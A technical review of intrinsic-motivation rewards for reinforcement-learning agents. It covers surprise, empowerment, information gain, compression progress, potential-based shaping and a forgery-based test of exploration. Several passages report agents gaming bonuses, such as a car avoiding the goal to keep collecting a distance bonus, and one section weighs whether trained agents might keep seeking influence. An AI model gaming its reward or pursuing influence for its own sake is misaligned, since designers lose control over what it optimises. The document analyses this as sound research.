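Boredom motivates an agent to leave but doesn't direct it anywhere in particular. *Boredom and curiosity*, a review of the psychology, compares boredom to hunger, which almost any food will satisfy, and curiosity to an appetite for a specific food. *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2019) presents an agent that combines the two.

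The agent makes two forecasts of what comes next. One, P, takes its action into account. The other, Q, knows the current state but not the action, so it has to learn what the agent usually does and what usually follows. An outcome loses its value as Q learns to forecast it without being told the action, which is how the model represents boredom. The agent earns a reward each time this happens:

r = D(P‖Q before learning) − D(P‖Q after learning)

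Yu and colleagues compare this to a game between a thrower and a catcher. The catcher enjoys getting better at anticipating throws, so the thrower has to keep inventing new ones.

Suppose an agent at the button machine has pressed 0 nine times in ten, and Q has learned this habit. If the agent starts to press both buttons equally often, and Q adjusts in one update, the average reward is 0.737 bits. After that, Q has nothing more to learn and the reward is zero, so the agent is bored with the machine. Its predictive power is still one bit per step, so an agent rewarded for predictive power would never leave.

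The agent could get more reward by changing its habits again. If Q followed only recent behaviour, the agent could alternate long runs of 0 with long runs of 1 and collect reward forever without learning anything about the machine. Yu and colleagues trained Q on the agent's stored experience, so each new change of habit should bring less reward.

Each agent was tested in a simulated square where some places pulled it in and others pushed it away. It acted for 30,000 steps, then kept training its forecasts on the data it had collected. The table gives the final error of P on data sampled evenly from the whole world, averaged over 128 runs.

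| How the agent chose its actions | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for making outcomes lose their value (boredom) | 1.24 |
| Rewarded for learning progress | 1.29 |
| Given rewards drawn from the boredom agents' records | 1.30 |
| Given random rewards that averaged zero | 1.63 |
| Acted at random | 22.1 |

The boredom agent's lead over learning progress was statistically clear but very small. More surprisingly, the agents in the third row did almost as well, even though they received rewards that other agents had earned at the same point in training, regardless of their own behavior. Even random rewards removed most of the error that came from acting at random. Much of the benefit may have come simply from pushing agents out of the place that pulled them in, where the randomly acting agents got stuck. The simulator had no noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether this kind of boredom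 would get an agent away from static.

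## Agents that combine novelty with control

An agent rewarded for learning stops receiving rewards once it has learned what it can, and empowerment gives an agent no reason to leave a machine it already controls. Each kind of reward seems to supply what the other lacks, so several groups have tried to combine them in one agent. One approach switches between rewarding the agent for surprise and rewarding it for avoiding surprise.

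### Two policies in one body

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, trained two policies that take turns moving the same agent. The Control policy receives SMiRL's reward for avoiding surprise during its turn. The Explore policy receives the negative of Control's reward on the next turn, so it does best by ending its own turn where Control can't avoid surprise.

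This makes noise much less attractive. If Explore hands over at the coin machine, Control can walk to the constant machine, and Explore gains little. An agent that simply maximised the entropy of its observations would behave very differently. If no two states can look the same, that entropy splits into two parts:

H(o) = H(s) + average of H(o|s)

The first part measures how evenly the agent visits the states s, and the second measures how noisy they look. An agent that can divide its time freely maximises the total by visiting each state in proportion to 2ʰ, where h is that state's noise in bits. If there are three quiet rooms and one that shows eight coin flips at every step, the agent spends 99% of its time in the noisy room.

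Fickinger and colleagues proved that their game avoids this if Control can always reach a quiet state within its turn of T steps. Every state is then at most T steps from one that the agent visits. In their grid of four rooms, some dark and some with flashing lights, the agent visited every room during training. Random network distillation got stuck on the lights, and SMiRL stayed in the dark rooms. In a room with randomly moving objects, Control eventually learned to lock the door so that Explore could not take the agent back in. On Atari games, without access to the points, the agent outscored four other methods in three of four games.

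Explore and Control take turns on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the agent has seen. If the agent can't reach a quiet place within one turn, Control can't escape the noise, and Explore can again earn reward from it. Longer turns would fix this but weaken the guarantee, which is only that the agent will come within one turn of each state.

### Letting the results decide

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the schedule with a choice based on results. Before each episode, a simple trial-and-error algorithm decides whether the agent will earn reward for surprise or for avoiding it. After the episode, the algorithm receives the score

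f = |H(agent) − H(random)| / |H(random)|

where H(agent) is the entropy of the states the agent visited and H(random) is the entropy for an agent that acts at random. The algorithm then favours whichever reward has produced the higher scores, while still trying the other occasionally. The reasoning is that a random agent controls nothing, so a large difference from it in either direction is a sign of control.

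This often worked. The agent learned to seek surprise in a maze, where it found the goal, and to avoid surprise in *Tetris*, where it survived to the end of the episode. In a large field of randomly moving butterflies, it learned to avoid surprise by catching them, since a caught butterfly stops moving. It caught more than half without any reward for doing so.

The score can also favor the wrong reward. When the large field was full of butterflies, the random agent caught many by accident. Catching the rest barely changed the entropy, while avoiding them changed it a lot, so the agent learned to avoid them. At intermediate densities, it switched between catching and avoiding them. In *Space Invaders* and *Seaquest*, an agent trained on the points had about the same entropy as a random one, so the score couldn't distinguish good play from bad.

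The button machine is the simplest example of the problem. Random pressing already produces the maximum entropy of 1 bit, so seeking surprise can't increase it, and f is 0. Pressing one button forever reduces the entropy to zero, and f is 1. The algorithm would therefore choose monotony, even though this is the only machine where the agent can control variety.

### A single reward that changes its effect

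Switching also makes learning harder, because the same action can earn a reward in one episode and a penalty in the next. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, propose one formula for both situations. It comes from expected free energy, without the built-in preferences over observations that usually go with it:

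U = I(θ; S′) − λ H(S′|θ) = H(S′) − (1 + λ) H(S′|θ)

S′ is the next state and θ is the unknown rules of the world. H(S′) is the surprise the agent expects, and H(S′|θ) is the part that would remain even if the agent knew the rules. With λ = 0, the reward is the information gain about the rules. A positive λ also penalizes noise, and the researchers added this penalty to the theory themselves.

The agent seeks surprising results as long as it can learn from them. After that, the first term is zero and the agent prefers actions with less noisy results. With λ = 0.5, the value in the paper's experiments, each of the first three symbols of the pattern machine gives a reward of 1 bit (counting the pattern as part of θ), and each flip of the fair coin gives −0.5 bits. The constant machine and the button machine both give zero, so the formula doesn't reward control.

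The noise penalty can also discourage learning. The first flip of a coin with an unknown bias provides 0.279 bits of information, but it contains 0.721 bits of noise on average. The formula subtracts half the noise, so the reward is 0.279 − 0.361 = −0.08 bits. Later flips have even lower rewards because they provide less information. An agent that followed the formula exactly would never test the coin. The working program reduces the penalty when the next few steps are expected to bring enough novelty.

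The program also can't compute the information gain exactly, so it uses a count bonus based on how often the agent has taken an action at a given position with a given number of butterflies left. It freezes the reward for a fixed period at a time to give the learning algorithm a stable target.

Furutanpey and Dustdar tested it on small versions of the butterfly field and the maze, with the same settings in both and 15 runs per method. For the maze, the table gives the highest success rate over any 20 episodes in a row.

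| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Peak success in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 2.29 | 0% |
| Minimising surprise (SMiRL) | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement among several models | 1.72 | 100% |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 100% |
| The new reward | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task itself | 4.11 | 93% |

SMiRL and disagreement each failed in one of the two worlds, while the new reward did reasonably well in both. Random network distillation, an older and simpler method, also did. It was slightly worse than the new reward with the butterflies and better in the maze. The paper doesn't compare the new reward with switching agents, although it takes both worlds from Hugessen and colleagues.

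The butterfly result also provides little evidence about whether the agent avoids noise. The count includes the number of butterflies left, so every catch makes familiar positions count as new, and novelty alone could explain the hunting. The butterflies disappear when caught, so the world contains no lasting noise for the agent to avoid. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet demonstrated noise avoidance. In the maze, the new reward's success rate fell to 4% by the end of training, as expected once the maze held nothing new.

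### Adding information gain to empowerment

A designer can also combine a reward for learning with a reward for control, calculating both from the agent's world model. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compares novelty, information gain and empowerment with the sum and the product of information gain and empowerment.

On the four machines, with empowerment measured one step ahead, the sum and the product behave very differently:

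| Machine | Information gain | Empowerment | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Button | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pattern, first three steps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pattern, afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product of information gain and empowerment is zero everywhere because no machine offers learning and control at the same time. The sum is more useful because, if information gain has even slightly more weight than empowerment, the agent does best by learning the pattern in three steps and then staying at the button machine. This is close to what someone who valued both learning and control would want, except that the agent could still press the same button forever.

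The first experiment used a grid with walls, deadly lava and slippery ice, and agents that counted the results of their actions at each position. Over 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it often slipped on the ice and died in the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started, probably because its model initially treated every result of an untried action as equally likely, which made unexplored places seem impossible to control. The agent rewarded for the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid, learned to avoid the ice and made more discoveries per death.

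The second experiment used DreamerV3, an established program that learns a compact internal description of the world from images. The researchers trained agents on intrinsic rewards in four kinds of world, then tested them with a task reward in new layouts. Novelty and information gain worked best in deterministic worlds, and empowerment worked best in random ones. Combined rewards generally did at least as well as either of their parts alone, but the benefit of combining them was smaller than in the first experiment.

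The other rewards failed. The novelty agent moved around very little because its internal description of familiar places kept changing, so they kept counting as new. The information-gain agent got stuck watching randomly moving walls. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that, in practice, information gain often rewards noise as if it were ignorance, but their formula for this agent suggests a more specific cause, because it compares the agent's belief about its current state before and after it sees the image. At the coin machine, that belief goes from even odds to certainty on every flip, so the agent gets a reward of 1 bit each time without learning anything about the machine's rules.

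### Influencing and being influenced

The agents in these experiments often had to choose between learning from their surroundings and controlling them. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, prove that a conflict of this kind is partly unavoidable. They define plasticity as how much an agent's observations influence its actions. In a single environment where the agent acts first at each step, it is

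plasticity = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

where Oᵢ and Aᵢ are the observation and action at step i. Each term measures how much the earlier observations reveal about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions already reveal. An agent that ignores what it sees has zero plasticity.

Empowerment is defined like plasticity, but with the roles of actions and observations swapped. The original definition assumed that the agent fixes its sequence of actions in advance. According to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), a 2011 extension let the agent react along the way. Under the extended definition, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent, and vice versa.

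Empowerment and plasticity trade off because, over the same period, they sum to the mutual information between all the agent's actions and all its observations, which can't exceed the entropy of either. With two buttons and a one-bit display, the total is at most 1 bit per step. An agent that presses buttons at random on the button machine has 1 bit of empowerment per step and no plasticity. If the buttons are disconnected and the display shows coin flips, an agent that presses the button matching the last symbol it saw has 1 bit of plasticity per step and no empowerment.

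Abel and colleagues illustrate the cases in between with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and a coin flip determines the light, while at the other end the lever controls the light completely. As the mouse moves toward the end where the lever works, it gains control but sees fewer changes that it didn't cause. It can still experience both at different times by moving back and forth.

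This limit is less restrictive than it may seem. It applies to the influence an agent actually has under its current policy, so an agent can follow what it observes while keeping the ability to take control later. An agent with a camera and many motors will also rarely come close to the limit. Plasticity also isn't a measure of learning, since the agent that copies coin flips has the maximum plasticity, and an agent in a fully deterministic environment has none, however much it learns.

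When two agents interact, a designer can reward influence in both directions. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, put two agents on a circle where each felt a buzz on crossing the other, the other's "shadow" or a fixed object. Agents came to prefer each other's company when rewarded for reciprocal interaction, but not when rewarded only for a form of curiosity. One of the reciprocal rewards goes to an agent both for influencing the other and for being influenced by it. Reciprocal rewards also helped the agents cooperate on tasks where only one of them earned a task reward.

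### When the bonus competes with the task

Adding an intrinsic reward to a task reward with a fixed weight β can change which policy is best. Suppose the constant machine gives a task reward of 0.05 per step and the coin machine gives none. If the intrinsic reward is surprise, the coin machine gives β per step, so for any β above 0.05 the best policy is to abandon the task and watch the coin.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell demonstrate the problem in *BAMDP Shaping* with 100 levers, one of which gives 10 points per pull. They added a bonus of ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. An agent that pulls a different lever one time in ten loses an average of 1 point per pull but gains a bonus of about 4.7 (with entropy in bits). Long after it had found the 10-point lever, the trained agent kept alternating between it and the others.

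One remedy is to reduce β gradually to zero. In the coin example, the agent chooses the task as soon as β falls below 0.05. But the designer has to choose the schedule without knowing how long exploration will take, and a bonus that fades before the agent has found the task reward no longer helps. Count bonuses and information gain fade on their own as the agent learns. The noise penalty in Furutanpey and Dustdar's reward doesn't, so it can permanently make an agent avoid a task with good but unpredictable payoffs. Still and Precup's formula puts the weight α on the task instead, so the designer would have to raise α.

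Lidayan, Dennis and Russell's own remedy is to change the form of the bonus. The designer picks a potential φ(h), a number that says how desirable the agent's history h is, for instance how much it has learned so far. The agent then earns the change in potential at each step:

bonus = γφ(new history) − φ(old history)

Adding up these bonuses with the discount factor γ cancels every intermediate value of φ. Over an unlimited lifetime, with φ bounded, only −φ(initial history) remains, which is the same whatever the agent does. If φ is the number of bits of the pattern that the agent knows and γ is 0.99, learning the pattern earns a discounted total of 2.91. After that, φ stays at 3 and every step brings a bonus of −0.03. The discounted total of these penalties is also 2.91, which cancels the gain. An agent that planned perfectly over its whole life would therefore ignore the bonus. The bonus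 helps real learning algorithms because they tend to undervalue information.

*BAMDP Shaping* proves two results about such bonuses. First, when designers train an agent to learn well across many worlds, bonuses of this form never change which way of learning is best, while any other form changes it in some world. Second, in ordinary episodic training, if φ is bounded and never falls, then after enough training any policy that maximises the total reward in an episode is also arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. This is because a bounded quantity that never falls must eventually stop rising noticeably, after which no policy can gain much from it. The proof requires all episodes to have the same length. If an episode can end early, the program has to add the rest of the bonus at that point.

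The researchers tested the idea on a car that must back up one side of a valley to gain enough speed to climb the other. The task reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal. With a plain bonus for distance from the bottom, the car learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. When φ was the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time, the car learned to reach the goal sooner than without a bonus.

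The guarantee is a limitation if we want the agent to keep playing. Predictive power gives an agent 1 bit of reward per step for as long as it uses both buttons equally, and a bounded potential cannot reproduce a reward that continues forever. A lasting reward for rich and predictable experience will therefore always conflict with some tasks, as it did when robots had to hold a pole still.

### Would the agent come to prefer the bonus?

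*BAMDP Shaping* warns that more powerful algorithms may get better at finding policies that collect the bonus but do worse at the task. The levers and the car are both good evidence of this for agents that are still earning the bonus, and a better optimiser would only find such policies faster.

A more serious worry is that a capable agent might keep pursuing novelty or influence for its own sake after training, when it is no longer rewarded for doing so. In an experiment in the paper that bears on this, the researchers trained a small network to learn, within each game, which of two slot machines was better. One machine paid out 10% of the time and the other 90%, and each game lasted ten pulls. The outer training program received a bonus for each pull of whichever machine had paid out first, but the network saw only the payouts. It still learned to stick with the first machine to pay, even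 when that was the worse one. The worse machine pays first one time in ten if a player tries the machines at random. When the researchers used the count of pulls of the first machine to pay as a potential, the network learned faster than without a bonus and still ended up with the best strategy.

So a bonus can leave behind a habit in an agent that never observes the bonus itself. But a habit in a ten-pull game is much simpler than a goal, and the experiment doesn't test what the network would do in a situation where the habit no longer increased the bonus. Turner's argument that training strengthens behaviour without making reward the agent's goal also applies to intrinsic rewards, and would make it less likely that an agent seeks the bonus itself. The argument is less reassuring about influence, because training on empowerment strengthens whatever behaviour gains influence, whether or not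 the agent cares about the reward. The theorems don't settle the matter either, because they show which policies earn the most reward, and two agents that earn the same reward in training can behave differently in a new situation.

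## How a reward can still pay for the wrong experience

Neither information gain nor compression progress rewards an agent for watching a coin it already understands. Whether they are safe from noise in general depends on what the designer measures, how much computing power the agent has and whether it remembers what it learns. The Alignment Forum's entry on an *unforeseen maximum* describes the general danger that a designer picks a simple criterion with a good outcome in mind, but something the designer never imagined satisfies it even better.

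### A die that pays on every throw

Belikov gives the example of a fair die. Suppose the agent knows that the die is fair, and its world model has a hidden variable z for the face that comes up. Before the throw, all six faces are equally likely, and afterwards the agent knows which one it was. The information gain about z is

H(z) before − H(z) after = ln 6 − 0 = 1.79 nats

or 2.58 bits, and the agent earns it again on every throw. The information gain about the die's bias is zero, because the agent already knows the bias. An agent can't gain more information about a fixed unknown than it lacked at the start, but every throw creates a new unknown.

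Splitting uncertainty into ignorance and noise doesn't settle which reward is right, because the split depends on which hidden fact the reward is about. All 2.58 bits count as ignorance if that fact is the die's face, but as noise if it is the die's bias. The agent that Mantiuk and colleagues found watching randomly moving walls had the same problem, since its reward measured information about its current state.

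Information about the current state is sometimes useful. A robot looking for its charger needs it, and the pattern on the pattern machine is a hidden state too. The charger's location and the pattern stay the same long enough for the agent to use what it has learned, but one throw of the die doesn't help predict the next. A designer could therefore reward information about the state only to the extent that it improves later forecasts, and the reward for the die would then be zero.

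Belikov calls the general problem "camping on a toy" and thinks that every information-based reward has it. A robot rewarded for empowerment could fill a notebook with random symbols, because what it writes is varied and under its control. Belikov doubts that changing the agent can solve this, and proposes changing the world instead. Every action would use energy, and low energy would make the agent's movements noisy, so it would lose control unless it left its toy to recharge. But the agent could go straight back to the toy afterwards.

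### Pseudorandom streams

A pseudorandom stream looks like coin flips to an agent that can't work out its seed. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, uses such a stream in an objection to compression progress, which Looks credits to Steve Rayhawk. It goes like this:

1. A generator turns a seed of n random bits into a stream of 2n bits, which the agent records.
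2. The agent can't work out the seed, so storing the stream takes about 2n bits.
3. The agent then looks up the seed, which was accessible all along.
4. It replaces the stream with the seed and the generator's short program, which together take about n bits.

The agent has made about n bits of compression progress, and a larger n would bring more. Such progress is even easier with a generator that stretches its seed further. If a 128-bit seed produces a million bits, looking up the seed saves nearly all of them. Looks remarks that most people would find such progress very uninteresting.

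The agent has found out where the stream came from, so it hasn't cheated. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) counts a new object as interesting if it makes the agent's earlier experience much shorter to describe, as the seed does. Schmidhuber's red boxes, each with a new pattern that is easy to learn, also provide reward until the boxes run out. If opening the red boxes seems worthwhile and collecting the seeds doesn't, the reason must be something other than compression progress.

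Looks also notes that the objection fails if only description length counts and the agent can find any program in a very broad class. The agent can then describe the stream as the output of whichever seed produces its first few bits. This takes about n bits, so looking up the seed saves almost nothing.

Some measures also add a term for running time, equal to the logarithm of the number of steps. Looks concludes that the seed would then save at most an amount that grows logarithmically with n. That bound seems too low. To single out one of 2ⁿ seeds, the description has to include about n bits of the stream, and searching through all the seeds adds a running-time term of about n + log n. The total is about 2n + log n without the seed and about n with it, so looking it up still saves about n bits.

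Schmidhuber intended compression progress for agents with limited computing power, which can't search through every seed. Looks suggests weighting data differently, so that the agent would get no reward for compressing such a stream but some for compressing books or pictures of faces. Looks admits this is less elegant. It also means the designer must decide in advance what is worth learning.

### Paying an agent to relearn

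An agent can gain only a limited amount of information from a fixed set of facts, unless it forgets them. Suppose there are two pattern machines, and the agent can remember only one pattern at a time. It learns the first pattern and earns 3 bits of learning progress, then learns the second for another 3 bits and forgets the first. If the reward measures progress only on the machine the agent is currently watching, forgetting the other pattern doesn't reduce the reward. The agent can alternate between the machines forever, relearning each pattern and earning 1 bit per step, as much as an agent rewarded for surprise earns at the coin machine.

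In *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023) show that forgetting can raise other intrinsic rewards. They trained agents with random network distillation on the game *James Bond*, in which every episode starts with the same image. The reward for that image kept rising during training, when it should have fallen. In a 10-by-10 grid, the reward for the starting point fell when every episode lasted 200 steps but rose when episodes gradually lengthened, because the network trained on more and more other places between visits to the start.

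Another experiment tested how forgetting affects a count bonus. In a world of six rooms, an agent with exact counts reached a score of 0.6 within 10 million steps. When the counts lost 0.1% of their value at every iteration, the score was almost zero.

*CURIOUS* (2018) describes a simulated agent that chose which of several skills to practise by the absolute size of its recent learning progress. When the agent forgot a skill it had mastered, the measured progress on that skill rose, so the agent practised it more. This helped the agent recover the skill. The same mechanism would do harm if the agent couldn't retain all its skills at once, because relearning one would make it forget another. None of these experiments shows an agent settling into an endless cycle of forgetting and relearning.

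Charging the agent for what it forgets looks like an obvious remedy. Bhaskara and Wang start from a reward of this kind, the fall in the model's error summed over every transition the agent has visited so far. But this sum counts each visit separately, which brings the problem back. Let the error on transition A be 1 when the model has forgotten it and 0 when the model knows it. The first visit earns 1, and forgetting A then costs 1. After the second visit, the history contains A twice, so relearning it earns 2 and forgetting it costs 2. The third visit earns 3. The total is

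1 − 1 + 2 − 2 + 3 = 3

or 1 for each visit. If the sum counted each distinct transition only once, the total would be 1 however often the agent relearned A.

Computing the full sum at every step would take too long, so their program rewards the agent for its current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain after training. This method also gives the agent a reward of 1 each time it returns to a forgotten transition.

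### A test that doesn't use a reward

It is hard to tell whether a reward encourages the wrong experience without an independent standard for the right one. Viteri and colleagues propose a standard based on comparing the evidence that two policies collect.

Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone with a long record of what happened under A can produce fake records, of any finite length, of what would have happened under B. The forger may use randomness but doesn't know which possible world is the real one. The fake records must have nearly the right probabilities in every possible world, and the error must shrink towards zero as A's record gets longer. If the forger can't also fake A's records from B's in this way, A explores strictly better.

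The error is the largest difference between the fake and true probabilities of any event in any possible world. So if someone has to make a decision with a payoff between 0 and 1, using the fake record instead of a real one lowers their best expected payoff by at most the error.

In the four-machine example, each of the eight patterns is a possible world. An agent that has watched the pattern machine for three symbols can simulate everything else, since it can flip its own coins and knows how the buttons work. An agent that has watched only the coin machine has to guess the pattern and is right one time in eight, so its error is ⅞ however long it watches. Watching the pattern machine is therefore strictly better exploration, even though its display is no livelier than the coin machine's.

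Viteri and colleagues use the test to check whether some other policy beats the policy that maximizes a given reward. The test is not biased toward novelty or control as such.

### The alarm and the lively display

The main example is the machine with an alarm that may never ring. At the start, the agent chooses between inspection and play. Only inspection tells it at that point whether the alarm will ring, but the agent then loses the display for good. The steps then alternate between the display and the alarm, and in both modes the agent sees whether the alarm rings. In play, each display step shows a digit that the agent picks with a button and a colour that a fair coin determines.

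An agent that inspects can fake a record of play without seeing the display, because it already knows the display's rule. It copies its alarm observations, flips a coin for each colour and fills in the digits the buttons would have produced.

The reverse doesn't work, because however long an agent has played without hearing the alarm, it might still ring later. Suppose the alarm never rings in one world and rings just after the record ends in another. Play gives the same record in both worlds, but inspection would have given opposite answers, so any forgery of that answer is wrong at least half the time in one of them. An agent that inspects with probability s therefore has an error of (1 − s)/2, however long it waits.

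To calculate the surprise reward, Viteri and colleagues give probability ½ to an alarm that never rings. The other half goes to the possible delays, with each delay half as likely as the one before. The expected surprise, in bits, is then:

| Step | Inspection | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| First display step | 0 | 1 |
| First alarm step | 0.5 | 0.811 |
| Second display step | 0 | 1 |
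| Second alarm step | 0.25 | 0.488 |

Play gives at least as much surprise as inspection at every step. The coloured display accounts for most of the difference, but the alarm steps also give more surprise, because an agent that skipped the inspection knows less about when the alarm will come. For every discount factor between 0 and 1, the policies that maximize surprise are exactly those that never inspect.

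Empowerment gives the same result for a different reason. The agent has 1 bit of control over each display step in play and none over the alarm, so play averages half a bit per step. Inspection averages zero because it turns off the display, the only thing the agent can influence. Looking further ahead, by any fixed number of steps, doesn't change the result.

In the example, the count bonus is 1/√(N + 1) for an observation that the agent has already made N times. After an inspection, nearly every observation is the same, so the bonus shrinks quickly. Over 64 steps, an agent that inspects can earn at most 18, while an agent that plays and always presses the same button is certain to earn more than 18.2. For every horizon of at least 64 steps, all the best policies skip the inspection, though the proof doesn't show that 64 is the exact threshold. Without a horizon, every policy earns an infinite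 total and an average of zero per step, so neither measure distinguishes between policies.

State entropy fails in a separate example with three rooms. From the first room, a test action leads to one of the other two rooms, depending on a hidden bit. A random action leads to either room with equal probability, and the agent then stays there. The test reveals the bit, but in any given world it always leads to the same room. Across many runs, the random action spreads the agent more evenly, so every policy that maximizes state entropy picks it and never learns the bit.

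Rewarding compression progress can fail too. Suppose one of two buttons reveals an unknown bit, the other produces a random bit, and every later observation repeats the first. Either button then produces a string of identical symbols, so how well the string compresses doesn't depend on whether its first symbol revealed the unknown bit or was random. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any ideal compressor chosen before the buttons are assigned their roles, there is an assignment under which at least one optimal policy presses the random button. They don't claim that every optimal policy fails, and they leave open what happens if the compressor is also given the possible worlds.

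### More reward for learning less

None of the rewards that failed on the alarm measures how much the agent's beliefs about the world change. Surprise depends on those beliefs, but it also rewards the agent for seeing the colours on the display, which reveal nothing about the alarm. A reward for changes in belief should do better, but how well it does depends on how it measures those changes.

The next example has sixteen equally likely worlds, one for each string of four bits. The agent chooses once, at the start, whether to see all four bits at once or to see the first three in sequence and never learn the fourth. The first choice is strictly better exploration, because an agent that knows all four bits can produce the record it would have got from seeing only three, while an agent that knows three has to guess the fourth, with an error of ½.

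One possible reward is the absolute change in belief, Σ |new probability − old probability|, summed over the worlds. When the agent sees all four bits at once, the true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16. The other fifteen worlds each lose 1/16, adding another 15/16 for a total of 1.875. When the agent sees a single bit, half of the remaining worlds double in probability and the other half fall to zero, so the total change is 1. Seeing three bits one at a time therefore gives a total reward of 3.

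| Reward, without discounting | All four bits at once | Three bits in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in belief | 0.938 | 0.438 |
| Hellinger change in belief | 1.5 | 1.757 |
| Absolute change in belief | 1.875 | 3 |

The Hellinger change is the squared change in the square roots of the probabilities. For every discount factor from 0.9 upwards, the best policy with either this reward or the absolute change is to learn less.

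Information gain and squared change avoid the problem because their expected totals depend only on what the agent believes at the start and at the end. The other two also depend on the steps in between. For example, seeing all four bits one at a time would give a total absolute change of 4, more than twice the reward for seeing them all at once.

The absolute and Hellinger rewards come from the 2013 paper by Orseau and colleagues, who proved that their information-gain agent learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. The four-bit example doesn't contradict such guarantees, because they cover only what the agent could still do. After the agent chooses the three bits, no later action reveals the fourth, so the agent can predict the result of every action still available. The new test starts from the beginning and includes the opportunity the agent gave up.

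Neither of these two rewards is bad in every world. On the alarm, both lead the agent to inspect, with or without discounting.

### When information gain is enough

Viteri and colleagues prove that, in worlds like the four machines, a policy that explores strictly better than another also gets more total information gain, as long as the gain isn't discounted. The same is true of the squared change in belief. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible worlds and that the agent starts by giving each a positive probability, but not that any policy can identify the real world with certainty.

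The result requires a finite number of worlds, because information gain is an average over worlds and the test is based on the worst one. A policy could do well on average and still fail badly in a very unlikely world. With finitely many worlds, if the least likely has probability a, the error in any single world is at most the average error divided by a. For eight equally likely patterns, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.008 on any one of them.

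The words "without discounting" also matter. Suppose one permanent choice reveals three bits immediately, and another reveals those three bits and a fourth, all after a delay of 29 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the four delayed bits are worth 4 × 0.99²⁹ = 2.99, slightly less than three bits now, so the best policy takes the three bits and never learns the fourth.

Discounting has the opposite effect in the alarm example, which has infinitely many possible worlds. With any discount factor below 1, or with a finite horizon, the policy that gains the most information inspects. Without either, every policy gains 2 bits in total, even if it never inspects. An agent that waits forever will hear the alarm if it rings, and the longer the silence lasts, the more confident the agent becomes that the alarm will never ring. The agent's average uncertainty falls to zero, although at every finite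 time it is still possible that the alarm will ring later.

The guarantee still holds for some infinite sets of worlds. Each world must have a positive probability, and the initial entropy must be finite. The main condition, roughly, is that if a series of worlds approaches some behaviour, that behaviour must itself be one of the possibilities. The alarm example breaks this condition because, as the delay grows, the worlds approach one in which inspection indicates that an alarm will come but it never does, and that world isn't on the agent's list.

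### What no score can fix

For sets of worlds without these guarantees, Viteri and colleagues construct a score directly from the test. They list enough experiments to approximate everything the agent could have done, and define

score = 1 − Σ wⱼ × (remaining error on experiment j)

where the weights wⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The remaining error is what is left after the agent has collected data for as long as it likes. Any strict improvement in exploration lowers at least one of these errors and raises none, so it always raises the score.

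Even with this score, an agent can't recover an opportunity it had to give up. Suppose there are two unknown bits, and the agent's first action permanently determines which one it sees. If it picks the first bit with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2 on the first bit and s/2 on the second. These errors always sum to 1/2, so no policy can make both zero, and any policy that improves on another for one bit does worse on the other. The designer's choice of weights then determines which compromise scores best.

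The score is also impossible to compute in general. A policy could run some computer program in the background, one step at a time, and look at an unknown bit only if the program finishes. The agent would learn the bit and get a high score if the program finishes, and get a low score otherwise. A method that could calculate the score of every such policy could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, which Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do. The same obstacle applies to any measure that respects the test and values looking at the bit more than never looking. It doesn't rule out finding good policies in a particular small world.

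The test also doesn't account for how useful knowledge is or how much computation it takes to use. A forger with unlimited time could find the seed of a long pseudorandom stream by trying every possible seed, so looking up the seed after seeing the stream hardly counts as exploration, even though it could help a real agent a great deal. But throwing the die forever does count as exploration if the designer treats every possible sequence of future throws as a different world, because each throw then reveals something about which world is real.

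These results all concern best policies. A trained agent may never find the best policy, and training can also provide evidence that a single run does not. For example, an agent that restarts the alarm machine many times may inspect in one episode and play in the next.

Viteri and colleagues compared rewards numerically, but they calculated policies from known probabilities and didn't train anything. They used 22 small sets of four or eight worlds and three-step policies. One method directly minimised the average error over all 128 possible three-step experiments. They then measured each policy's error on the hardest of 32,768 four-step experiments. The direct method beat the squared change in belief in 18 sets, tied in two and lost in two, but they had designed this comparison after looking at the cases. In an earlier benchmark with ten sets of worlds, where they had fixed the criteria in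 advance, a similar method tied five times and lost five times. The case for replacing information gain in practice is therefore still weak.

### Checks for a designer

These cases suggest several checks, most of which are possible on paper or in a very small simulation.

1. Write down exactly which unknown the information is about, then calculate the reward for a source that the agent already understands. A known die should pay nothing. If it pays on every throw, the reward is measuring something that the world keeps redrawing.

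2. Let the model learn one thing, forget it while learning another, and learn it again. If the total reward grows with every round, the agent can earn without limit from a fixed amount of knowledge. Measuring progress on a fixed set of stored observations, each counted once, makes the losses cancel the gains when there is no discounting.

3. Give the agent the same evidence all at once and in several pieces. Without discounting, the expected total should be the same. Absolute change in belief fails this check, with 1.875 for four bits together and 4 for the same bits one at a time.

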